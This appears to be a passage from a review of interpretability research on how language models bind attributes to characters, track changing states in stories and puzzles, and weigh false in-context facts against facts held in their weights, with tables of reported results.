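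Each test used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly, so we learn how it succeeds but little about why it fails. The results suggest that the model stores labelled information at the story's tokens and assembles an answer later because the story comes before the question. This is roughly what the hypothesis of no standing story world would predict. Stories in which things change are a harder test. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) identifies a small set of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models that updates bindings after a change.

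### Three ways to find the right character

Ordering IDs work well for two characters, but a novel may have dozens. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups of linked items and found that models combine three mechanisms. The *positional* mechanism finds a group by its place in the list, such as "the second group". The *lexical* mechanism finds it by the word in the question, such as "the group with Ann in it". The *reflexive* mechanism follows a pointer directly to the answer's token.

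All three normally give the same answer, so the researchers needed pairs of lists on which they would disagree:

| Place in the list | Original list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They ran the model on the second list, saved the activation at the last token just before the model retrieved its answer, and copied it into the run on the original list. If the activation carries "the second group", the model will answer "jam". If it carries "the group with Ann in it", the answer will be "ale", and if it carries a pointer to the token "pie", the answer will be "pie". If copying the activation has no effect, the answer will still be "tea".

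The model could also have answered "pie" because the patch copied the finished answer. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second list so that Ann loved cod, which appears nowhere in the original list. The same patch no longer produced the second list's answer, "cod", as expected if it copied a pointer, since the original list had no "cod" to point to. Patching one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word, did produce "cod".

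The study tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, one about boxes and one about music. It tested two of the models on all ten of its tasks. When the list had 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer if it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers if it pointed to the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one it pointed to, so the model seems to have represented the position only approximately.

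The other two mechanisms make up for this, and which matters more depends on the question. If the text says that Tim loves tea and the question asks what Tim loves, the lexical mechanism can find the token "tea", because it comes after "Tim" and can carry information about him. If the question asks who loves tea, the model relies on the reflexive mechanism instead, because attention only runs backwards and the token "Tim" can't carry information about tea.

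Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula that gives each group $i$ a score:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i\mid i_P,\sigma^2)+w_{\text{lex}}\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The positional term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, the position the mechanism points to, and its width $\sigma$ depends on that position. The lexical term adds to the score of group $i_L$, and the reflexive term adds to the score of group $i_R$, with weights $w$ that the researchers fitted to the data. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions for the smallest Gemma model scored 0.95 on average. A version that assumed the model relied only on exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all the groups as equally likely.

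To make the lists a little more like ordinary prose, the researchers put filler sentences between the groups. The pattern held up well at first, even when the text became ten times longer. But as the filler grew, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional one did not become precise enough to replace it. At about 10,000 tokens, there was almost no positional information for groups in the first half of the text, except the first group, though it remained stronger in the second half.

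Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "positional" to describe a group's place in the order of groups, not a token's place in the text. Feng and Steinhardt had found that binding barely depends on token position. When they altered the model's position signals so that two names appeared to swap places, the answers hardly changed. An ID that amounts to "the second pair" could survive that change and still be positional in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' sense.

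These results are a reason to test models on fiction with larger casts and to ask about characters introduced in the middle. A model might answer correctly about Orla and Finn by tracking who came first, but confuse the ninth and tenth guests at a wedding. Real stories could be easier than these lists because novelists mention important characters repeatedly, while each item in the lists appeared only once before the question.

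### Reading whole statements from activations

An ordinary probe might detect "Italy" at one token and "Greg" at another without showing that Greg lives in Italy. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as the difference between finding a concept, such as *cat*, and finding a proposition, such as *the cat sat on the mat*. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used binding to combine detected concepts into propositions.

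Their method begins with four simple probes, for names, countries, jobs and foods. Each probe checks every token and reports either a value, such as "Italy", or nothing. The next step is to measure how strongly each country, job or food is bound to each name:

$$d(Z_s,Z_t)=Z_s^{\top}U S^2 U^{\top}Z_t$$

Here $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ are the activations at two tokens. The matrix $U$ identifies the *binding subspace*, the small set of directions that carry binding information, and $S$ weights those directions by importance. The method pairs each attribute with the name that gives the highest $d$. The type of attribute determines the relation, since a country can only be where someone lives. For example, if "Italy" matches "Greg" best, the output is LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

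To find the subspace, Feng and colleagues started with two people and two countries and moved the binding vectors to their midpoints, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then looked for pairs of small changes, one to the names and one to the countries, that together made the correct answers more likely. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap bindings between people. The same dimensions also worked for a third person, although the search had used only two people.

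The researchers tested the probes on Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text gave the country, job and favourite food of two people. The probes learned only from plain templates, but the tests included short stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same facts and Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact directly.

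| Text | All six right: probes | All six right: asking | Overlap: probes | Overlap: asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Stories, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 55% | 4% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer them wrongly | 9% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |

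Overlap is the number of statements that the probe's list and the true list share, divided by the number of distinct statements in the two lists combined. If one of six statements is wrong, the overlap is $5/7$, or about 0.71. An average of 0.90 on the stories therefore means the probes were usually right or nearly right, even though they got all six statements right in only about half of the stories.

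When nothing interfered with the model, asking it questions worked at least as well as probing it, but the probes were more useful when its answers became unreliable. An instruction to "Always answer the opposite" ruined the model's answers but left the probes' accuracy on the stories unchanged. This is perhaps unsurprising, because a model has to work out the right answer before it can give the opposite one. Training the model to answer Spanish questions wrongly was a harder test. The probes seldom recovered all six facts, but they recovered most of them, even though the model gave none correctly.

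The case most relevant to fiction involved gender stereotypes. In one text the nurse is male and the chief executive is female, and the model has to give the chief executive's gender. Its answers leaned towards the stereotype, and the probes' outputs did too, but much less. Feng and colleagues concluded that the bias affects both how the model binds attributes to people and how it answers questions about them. A story that contradicts what a model has learned might therefore affect the binding as well as the answers.

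The method is still far from able to handle a novel. It detects only values from its four categories, so it would miss that Finn is a thief unless "thief" were on its list of jobs. With three people, the measure $d$ did not clearly separate the second from the third.

Even when a probe correctly reads a character's attribute, the model may not use that information to answer questions. In *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026), Qwen3-32B read descriptions of eight characters for a story, each of which implied a trait such as bravery or patience. At the full stops in a character's description, probes could read that character's trait and usually the previous character's too. The two traits were represented in largely separate directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call slots. The model used the previous character's slot to work out who came after whom and whether neighbouring characters had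 conflicting traits. It did not use that slot to answer a question such as "Is anyone in the story tall?", although the slot contained the answer.

A probe that finds "brave" at a token describing Bob may have picked up Alice's trait from the slot for the previous character, so this result doesn't show that the model has confused the two. The limits on this slot may also explain some failures. Many models struggled with "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", which requires linking "food" to both people. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled such sentences correctly, so newer models may bind more flexibly.

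### What binding leaves out

A binding ID can link the Eiffel Tower to Rome, but these results don't show that models mark the link as fictional. Models presumably bind a name to a job in the same way in a biography as in a fairy tale. The swap test couldn't have found such a mark, because it measures the difference between two binding vectors from the same text, and the subtraction would remove any component meaning "this is made up" that both pairs shared. Detecting the mark would require a text that contains both a real value and an imaginary one.

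In a typical text from *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, and the text ends by mentioning the cup again. At that last mention, probes on Qwen2.5-3B identified the real colour with 96% accuracy and the painted one with 94%, compared with 25% for guessing. Steele and colleagues also report a separate signal, the *space index*, that selects which of the two colours the model gives. Changing at most four directions in the activations was enough to control the choice.

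The signal also appeared outside paintings. The researchers learned a set of directions from hypothetical statements and applied it to other contexts, such as beliefs and the past. On a scale where 0 is no better than random directions and 1 is as good as in the original context, these directions scored 0.73 on Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 on Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 on Falcon3-3B. Directions learned from paintings, the example of fiction in this comparison, transferred less well.

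This is the best evidence in these studies that models label the context in which a fact holds, but it comes from three small models and from sentences that state their context more explicitly than a novel would. More importantly, the prompt stated both the real colour and the painted one, so the model could look up either in the text. The tower story, by contrast, never mentions Paris. The space index might help a model choose between two places that the text mentions, but these experiments don't show whether it can also help it retrieve a fact stored in its weights.

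## Testing whether the story's current state is stored or worked out when asked

Suppose the wizard has just moved the Eiffel Tower to Cairo. Before anyone asks where the tower is, the model may already have stored its current location, or it may have stored only separate pieces of information from which it will work out the location when asked. The answer will be "Cairo" either way, so researchers have probed for a stored state and looked for texts on which the two methods give different answers.

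### Beakers and text adventures

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for a stored state in BART and T5, two early language models. Both have an encoder that processes the whole text before a separate decoder generates any output. The encoder's attention runs in both directions, so the activations at an early word can reflect events that come later in the text.

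The researchers trained language models to continue two kinds of text. In Alchemy, the text lists the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld generates simple adventure games in which a player opens doors and picks things up. The researchers then froze the models' weights and trained linear probes to predict the current state of each thing from the models' activations at the words that mention it. For example, from the activations at "the second beaker has 2 red", the probe was trained to predict what that beaker held after all the instructions so far.

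With T5, the probes got 75.5% of the beakers and 96.9% of the TextWorld entities completely right. They recovered the whole state correctly in 14.3% of Alchemy cases and 53.8% of TextWorld cases. Li and colleagues also tried a form of patching, using two texts about the same seven beakers. In one text the first beaker was drained, and in the other the second was. They copied the second beaker's activations from the run in which it was drained into the other run. The result should represent a situation in which both beakers are empty, which neither text described. T5's next instruction made sense for that situation 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts without patching.

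This study's trivial cases led Kim and Schuster to design the box puzzle. In 62.7% of the Alchemy cases, the beaker's contents were the same as at the start. In another 24.9%, the beaker had started with liquid and ended up empty, which the word "drain" alone can reveal. The probe got 86.8% of these easy cases right but only 3.1% of the rest. In TextWorld, always giving the most common answer from the training data, without reading what the player did, scored 88.5%. The patching experiment had a similar weakness because every patch came from a text in which the beaker was drained. The patches may have carried over only "drained" about the contents.

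The reanalysis leaves little evidence of a stored state, but it doesn't show that there was none. The hard Alchemy cases also require arithmetic and some knowledge of how colours mix (red and green liquids make brown, for example), so a model could keep track of every pour and still get the mixture wrong.

### Probing for a running record

Tang and colleagues returned to the question with the box puzzle and newer models, mainly CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama 2 with further training on computer code. They compared three kinds of probe, all applied to the last word of an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the":

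- *Global* probes report which of the seven boxes an object is in, or that it is in none of them.
- *Local* probes report whether an object is in the box that the question is about.
- *Mention* probes report whether the text has mentioned an object at all.

Each kind has 100 probes, one for each object the puzzles can contain. Any given puzzle leaves out most of these objects, so a probe could score well by always predicting that its object is absent. Tang and colleagues therefore focused on accuracy for objects the text mentioned.

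The global probes stayed below 0.3, with chance at about 0.12. The local probes reached about 0.9, with chance at about 0.5, and the mention probes also did well. The model therefore seems to represent which objects have been mentioned and what is in the box in question, but not the contents of all seven boxes at that point. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

A score of 0.9 makes the local probes look better than they are. If a puzzle mentions nine objects and the box in question holds one, a probe that always answers "no" is right about eight out of nine, or 89%. Other figures are more informative. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were actually there. When Tang and colleagues trained probes one step earlier, at the box number in the question, those figures were 36% and 9%. The model evidently gathers most of the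 information at the very end.

The global probes could also have missed a stored state, because by the last word of the question the model no longer needs the contents of the other six boxes and might have stored them elsewhere. Tang and colleagues checked for this by probing the box number in each operation, before any question, for the contents of that box so far. The probes found 29% of the objects in CodeLlama-13B and 51% in Llama-3.1-70B, and about 85% of the objects they reported weren't in the box. This is the closest test of a stored current state, but it covered only the last layer, whose activations the model turns directly into a prediction of the next word, so it could have missed a record in the middle layers.

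Tang and colleagues' results suggest that the model combines the relevant sentences in parallel, rather than applying the changes one at a time as the question passes through its layers. If it applied them one at a time, the box's earlier states should be easiest to read in earlier layers and its final state in later ones, but they found no such order.

CodeLlama-13B is not good at this puzzle. It gave a box's exact contents in fewer than 30% of cases, even excluding empty boxes, which it handled especially badly. Llama-3.1-70B scored between 26% and 56% with the same style of prompt, depending on the number of operations. The test of earlier states used only puzzles that the model had solved, so that result at least doesn't come from failed attempts. But a model that tracks boxes more reliably could do it in a different way.

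### How a model removes an object

When an operation adds an object to a box, CodeLlama-13B links the object to the box number and later retrieves it by its place in the order, much like the lookbacks described earlier. Removing an object is harder to explain because the model has to avoid outputting a word that is still in the text.

Tang and colleagues first compared the model's scores for each object with and without a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". The sentence made the jar less likely relative to the other objects when the question was about Box 2, as it should. But it also made the jar less likely, by a smaller amount, when the question was about a different box. Most of the models they tested from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families showed this effect.

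Next they trained probes to classify each pairing of an object and a box as never true, true or removed. In the early layers, the probes could detect a "removed" tag at both the word "jar" and the number "2". They then erased each tag in turn to find out which one the model uses. Erasing the tag at "jar" brought the jar back into the answer, but erasing the one at "2" made no difference, even though that tag would identify the box the jar had left.

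The model therefore treats a removed object as removed from everywhere. This gives the right answer in the original puzzle, where no object is ever in two boxes. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which it would fail, and wrote 300 examples of each. To repair the error, they erased the tag at the object's name in a single layer.

| Situation | Object wrongly left out, 13B | Object wrongly left out, 70B | Failures repaired, 13B | Failures repaired, 70B |
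|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The pill is the clearest case. The instruction about the hat makes no sense, and a person might also guess that the writer had confused the boxes. The peach case requires the model to identify which event came last, so erasing a tag can't fully repair it. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed on the peach case, so its 50% repair rate is based on only a few examples.

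Stories often contain two things with the same name. Suppose a thief takes a lantern from the cellar while another lantern remains in the attic. If a model tracks objects in stories as it does in descriptions of boxes, it may omit the second lantern when asked what is in the attic. This is an inference, since Tang and colleagues tested only boxes, and a novelist would probably distinguish the lanterns by calling one of them brass or broken. An investigator could check it by asking the same question about a version without the theft and a version in which the thief takes a candlestick. If the model omits the attic lantern only when the thief takes the other one, the tag is a likely cause.

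The same inference suggests how a story could affect answers about reality. If the wizard makes the Eiffel Tower vanish from Rome, a tag on its name might make the model less likely to mention it when asked for a famous landmark in Paris. Asking where the tower is wouldn't reveal this, because the answer is a city and the tag is on the tower's name. An investigator should therefore ask both questions.

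### Why models trained on shuffles behave differently

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found models that do combine changes into an up-to-date state. They trained small models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. Each shuffle is written as a code such as 42315, which swaps the first and fourth objects and leaves the others in place. After every shuffle, the model has to give the resulting order.

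Many of the models learned to combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then pairs of pairs. This works because the grouping doesn't affect the result:

$$a_0a_1a_2a_3=(a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$$

Here $a_t$ is the shuffle at step $t$. After $l$ layers, the activation at that step represents the combined effect of the last $2^l$ shuffles:

$$h_{t,l}=a_{t-2^l+1}\cdots a_t$$

Seven layers are therefore enough for 100 shuffles, since $2^7=128$. The other models also used a shortcut. Any shuffle is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps, and knowing whether the number is even or odd rules out half of the possible orders. These models computed this in their early layers, then found the exact order by combining shuffles in a similar way.

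Probes and patching both supported this account. Probes could read the current order at a share of steps that grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer. For the patching, the researchers changed the first shuffle and then restored the original activations up to a certain step. The deeper the layer, the more steps they had to restore to recover the original answer, as expected if information from the first shuffle had already moved to later steps.

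Neither this study nor Tang and colleagues' found a model that applies events one by one. But the shuffle models work out the current state at every step, whereas CodeLlama-13B seems to work out only the part it needs. Tang and colleagues suspect that the wording of the puzzles explains the difference. The text of a box puzzle includes each object and the box it goes into, so the model can copy the answer, but a code like 42315 doesn't give any object's location. The training also differed, because the shuffle models had to report the state after every change and so had to compute it, while a model trained on ordinary text seldom has to know what is in seven boxes at once. Since the studies differ in both wording and training, comparing them can't show which matters more. Li, Guo and Andreas also leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

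A story in which the wizard shrinks the tower, puts it in his pocket and flies to Cairo could separate the two explanations. No sentence says that the tower is in Cairo, so a model has to combine two events to locate it. If the wording is what matters, probes should find the tower's location more easily at the end of this story than at the end of one that states where he put it.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts changes into four levels of increasing difficulty. At the first level, a value never changes once set. At the second, new values replace old ones. At the third, a new value depends on the old one, and at the fourth, values can trade places. The Gemini, Claude and GPT models tested did well on the first two levels. On the other two, they got much worse as the sequences grew longer, and they scored close to zero on the hardest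 problems. A story in which the wizard moves the tower to a named city belongs to the second level, while one in which he keeps swapping the tower with the Colosseum belongs to the fourth. Success with the first kind of story is therefore weak evidence that a model can track the second.

### When a probe finds nothing

The case against a running record rests partly on the failure of linear probes to find one, but a linear probe can miss information that is there. The best-known example is a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), linear probes did poorly at reading whether each square was black, white or empty, while a slightly more complex, nonlinear probe did much better. On an untrained model, the nonlinear probe got about 26% of squares wrong, hardly better than a linear one, so its success on the trained model did not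 come from its extra complexity alone.

The linear probes had failed because they used the wrong labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the model represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes worked well too with those labels, and in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) their accuracy rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last. A model given a box puzzle might likewise record something like "where the last object went", which a probe trained to predict box numbers would miss.

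A more powerful probe creates the opposite problem. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on short stories in which people carry objects between rooms. If Mary picks up a football and then walks into the kitchen, the reader has to infer that the football is there too. A linear probe at the end of each sentence gave the right location for 42.0% of objects. A more elaborate decoder reached 98.1% by working out where each person was and who was holding what, then applying the rule that an object moves with whoever holds it.

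The decoder's success doesn't show that the linear probe missed an accurate record, because the decoder could follow the story by itself. When Liu gave it only the vectors for the words of each sentence, from before the model had processed them, it scored 98.5%. Its success is therefore almost no evidence of what the model had worked out. Investigators should also run every probe on an untrained model or on raw word vectors, and count only the improvement over that baseline as evidence about the model.

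The model's errors therefore support Tang and colleagues' conclusion better than the probe that found nothing. A model that used an accurate record of Box 3 should not omit the pill because of something that happened to Box 0. CodeLlama-13B did so in more than half of the examples, and erasing one tag corrected most of those errors. A weaker record could still exist alongside the tag. Removing an object lowered its rank more when the question was about the box it had left, and Llama-3.1-70B made fewer of these errors, so both models have some information about which box the object left.

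### Components that respond to stories

A model might also have components that specialise in story worlds. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of three models that become more active the more a text resembles a story. The most responsive parts were *features*, patterns that a separate tool, a sparse autoencoder, picks out of the residual stream. The researchers *ablated* these features (set them to zero) and measured how the model's accuracy changed. They then compared this with the effect of ablating the same number of random features. The figures below show the difference in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

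| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right ending for a short story in English | −9.1 ± 2.3 | −6.4 ± 1.9 |
| Questions about causes and effects in personal blog posts (CosmosQA) | −2.8 ± 2.2 | −1.6 ± 0.9 |
| Elementary science questions (OpenBookQA) | +2.6 ± 2.5 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| Preferring true answers to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +2.8 ± 2.2 | +2.5 ± 2.2 |

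Without these features, the models did worse on stories, with no comparable drop on science questions. This may mean that models handle fiction and fact with partly separate mechanisms, but the evidence is mixed. Two other tests of whether answers stick to the facts supplied gave inconsistent results, and in Llama the effect on story endings almost disappeared in Russian, Chinese and Hindi. The random features used for comparison also came from different layers and may have been less active to begin with, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

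These features don't seem to store the facts of a story, such as where the tower is. The researchers divided them into three groups by whether their activity best matched a text's characters, sequence of events or world-building. Ablating the world-building group lowered the world-building ratings of the stories the models then wrote by 0.77 points in Gemma and 0.44 in Llama, on a 1-to-5 scale, but ablating the character group lowered the same ratings by about 1.6 points in both models. The descriptions of many features also concerned punctuation and sentence endings. The features probably help a model recognise and continue a story.

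### Where the fictional world is

If the results for boxes hold for stories, they favour the hypothesis that the model does not keep the story's current state stored as a whole. Questions about the tower and the Colosseum would each make the model put together a different part of that state, and if nobody asked, it might never work out either part.

In that case, the wizard's move to Cairo leaves the notes about Rome in place, and the model has to favour the later notes when it answers. This would help explain why most wrong answers on Wang and Sun's long lists of changing values were values the item had held earlier.

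This also affects where to look for overwriting. If the model doesn't store the tower's location in a single place, the story's location and the real one would interact only when the model answers a question, so an investigator should look for Paris at the question's last tokens.

Models that reason in writing before they answer are a partial exception, because they can write "the tower is now in Cairo" and read it back later. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning improves entity tracking because writing down the state breaks a long series of changes into short stretches, over which the tags fade less. Such a model may actually store the current state, but in its own text, where an investigator can read it without a probe.

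## Testing what happens to a known fact when the story contradicts it

If a model works out the tower's location only when someone asks, Rome and Paris can compete only at the end of the question. The simplest way to set up that competition is to write "The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome. The Eiffel Tower stands in" and let the model continue. It can copy "Rome" from the first sentence or recall "Paris" from its weights. Since 2023 researchers have traced how the two answers compete inside models, almost always using false sentences like this one, with no story around them. Their results therefore show more about the competition than about how models treat fiction.

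### How Paris can lose without being erased

A model's raw score for a possible next word is the word's *logit*. The model computes it by comparing the residual stream at the last token with a vector that stands for the word. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the logit is a sum too. Leaving out a rescaling step,

$$\text{logit}(v)=w_v\cdot h=\sum_c w_v\cdot o_c,$$

where $h$ is the residual stream after the last layer, $w_v$ is the vector for word $v$ and $o_c$ is what component $c$ added. An investigator can use this to work out how much each head or feed-forward layer did for Paris and for Rome. Ordinary recall also works by addition. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that several mechanisms, none of them sufficient alone, combine to produce a known fact.

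Suppose the contributions for the tower sentence are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Source of the contribution | Paris | Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Recall from the weights | +12 | +5 |
| Heads that copy words from the text | 0 | +12 |
| Heads that suppress copied words | 0 | −3 |
| Total | 12 | 14 |

If only these two words count, the probability of Rome is

$$P(\text{Rome})=\frac{e^{14}}{e^{14}+e^{12}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}}\approx 0.88,$$

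which leaves 12% for Paris. A model that always outputs its top word would answer "Rome" every time. Without the false sentence, Rome would score only 5 and Paris would get 99.9%. The sentence has cut the probability of Paris from 99.9% to 12%, yet Paris's own score has stayed at 12.

A low probability for Paris is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the fact. The evidence would be stronger if Paris scored no higher than a city unrelated to the tower, such as Madrid. A score means little by itself, because adding the same amount to every word's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

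### The heads behind each answer

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested this conflict with capital cities. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks what the capital of Poland is. They made 62,992 prompts by pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals. Pythia-1.4b answered with the city in the prompt 26% of the time and the real capital 43%.

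Yu and colleagues then calculated how much each of the model's 384 attention heads raised one city's logit relative to the other's. One head in layer 15 stood out for promoting the real capital. Multiplying its output by −0.7 raised the share of answers from the text to 86% and cut real capitals to 4%. Amplifying the head had much less effect, raising real capitals only to 50%. The head seems to be specific to geography, because it promoted place names in general. When they applied the same settings to other kinds of fact, such as who makes a product, both the true and the false answers became less common.

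*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of facts, using prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, favoured the false word in 96% of 10,000 prompts. At the last token, the later feed-forward layers tended to favour the false word too, though less than the attention heads did. This is counterintuitive because earlier research had located factual recall in feed-forward layers, so they might be expected to promote the true word.

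The two heads that helped the true answer most did so mainly by attending to "Google" and lowering its score. They barely raised the true answer's own score. When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by five, true answers rose from 4% to 50%. In the invented example, this would be like changing the suppression from −3 to −7. Rome's score would drop to 10, and Paris, still at 12, would become the more likely answer, at 88%.

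*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B but found problems with the test. GPT-2 had learned the true answer to only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so the set had to be filtered again. Many product names also contained the answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" does, which helps explain why the original study found the true answer at the tokens for the product. To avoid the same problem, a story that changes a landmark's location should use one like the Eiffel Tower, whose name doesn't include its city, rather than the London Eye.

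The repeated sentence had also made copying too easy. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second half of the prompt with a question, such as which company developed the iPhone, GPT-2's true answers rose from 5% to 50% without any change to its heads. When they also boosted the two suppressing heads, false answers fell from 2,171 to 175 out of 4,329. True answers rose from 2,158 to 2,751, and the other 1,403 answers were neither. One would expect this if the heads suppress the false word without promoting the true one.

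The results were much less clear-cut in Llama 3.1 8B. Disabling its main copying head, or boosting the two heads that most promoted the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either a larger set of heads is involved in this model, or the method failed to find the heads responsible.

### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that whether an attention head favours the text or the model's memory can depend on how the text presents the false fact. An investigator therefore can't identify these heads once and rely on them for every story. The researchers gave Gemma-2b false capitals in two forms, a bare sentence and a coherent passage with made-up supporting evidence. They silenced each head in turn and ranked the heads by how much this changed the answers to the bare sentences. Two of the top four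 had the opposite effect when the passage replaced the sentence. Silencing one of these raised the probability of the text's answer by 0.13 with the sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the passage.

The effects of silencing several heads at once also weren't additive. With the passage in the prompt, the true capital had a probability of 0.03. Silencing the most useful head raised it to 0.12 and silencing the top three raised it to 0.24, but silencing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Changing one head alters the input to later heads, which may then behave differently.

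To get around this, Li and colleagues ran the model twice on the same prompt. They saved the outputs of a few selected attention heads from the first run and added scaled copies of them in the second. This almost completely reversed the model's tendency to answer from the text, even with the persuasive passages. Because the added outputs came from the model itself, the true capital must have been available in the model all along, even when its probability was close to zero.

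*Entropy neurons* are single units in a feed-forward layer that change how widely a model spreads its probabilities but hardly change which words rank highest. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether these neurons hold back copying from the context in five models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B. They selected fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the last layer's neurons and fixed each one at its average activation. In three of the models, this changed the source of the answers more often than fixing at least 98% of random sets of neurons did.

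But the effect was tiny. Between 0.1% and 1% of answers changed source, and in four of the five models, most of those changes were from an answer that matched neither source to the one in the text. In Llama-3-8B, only 0.5% of the answers from memory switched to the text, compared with 0.9% for random neurons. Entropy neurons may reduce copying a little, but they don't determine whether the model answers from memory or from the text.

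### What decides the winner

Yu and colleagues found that models are more likely to stick to the real capital when the country appears often in their training data. Models were also less likely to accept the text's city if that city was common in the data, and larger models relied more on memory. In *Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026), Fouilhé, Asher and Muller retested these claims on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and roughly 1,900 on five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or which sport an athlete plays.

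Larger models gave the real fact more often, with a correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory across all the models and kinds of fact. The effect of a country's frequency held in 17 of the 31 models but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B. Training beyond the basic stage had no consistent effect. It raised answers from memory by 21 percentage points in the instruction-trained Ministral-3 models and lowered them by 13 points in Qwen3. Some of the small models didn't know the facts. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't say who wrote the books even without a false sentence, so they had no remembered answer for the text to override.

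The wording of the question had a larger effect than anything else tested. With a plain question and answer format, Qwen3-14B favoured the real capital in none of the prompts. When the question was an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", it favoured the real capital in 95% of them. The false sentence was the same in both cases, and "Of course" contains no information about Poland, so the false sentence can't have erased the model's information that Warsaw is the capital.

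Stories are longer than one sentence and often repeat important facts, so several of the other results bear on them. When the false sentence was repeated once, the Pythia models followed the text between 85% and 97% of the time. Replacing the sentence with a supporting passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models follow the text more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. With an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, Pythia-2.8b followed the text 93% of the time, up from 29%, but a similar paragraph had the opposite effect in some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models. A model may therefore treat a fact in the middle of a story differently from the same fact on its own.

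Some of these differences may arise because experiments put models in different situations. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (May 2026), Jeripity Venkata proposed dividing the experiments into three *regimes*. In the first, the model is given only the contradicting text, and the result depends on how coherent that text is. In the second, the model has already given its own answer, so the result depends on how well it learned the fact. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use.

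The study tested this with 9,970 calls to five models. It divided its main set of 450 questions, mostly about films and books, into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer.

| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer: obscure subjects | After giving its own answer: famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
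|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

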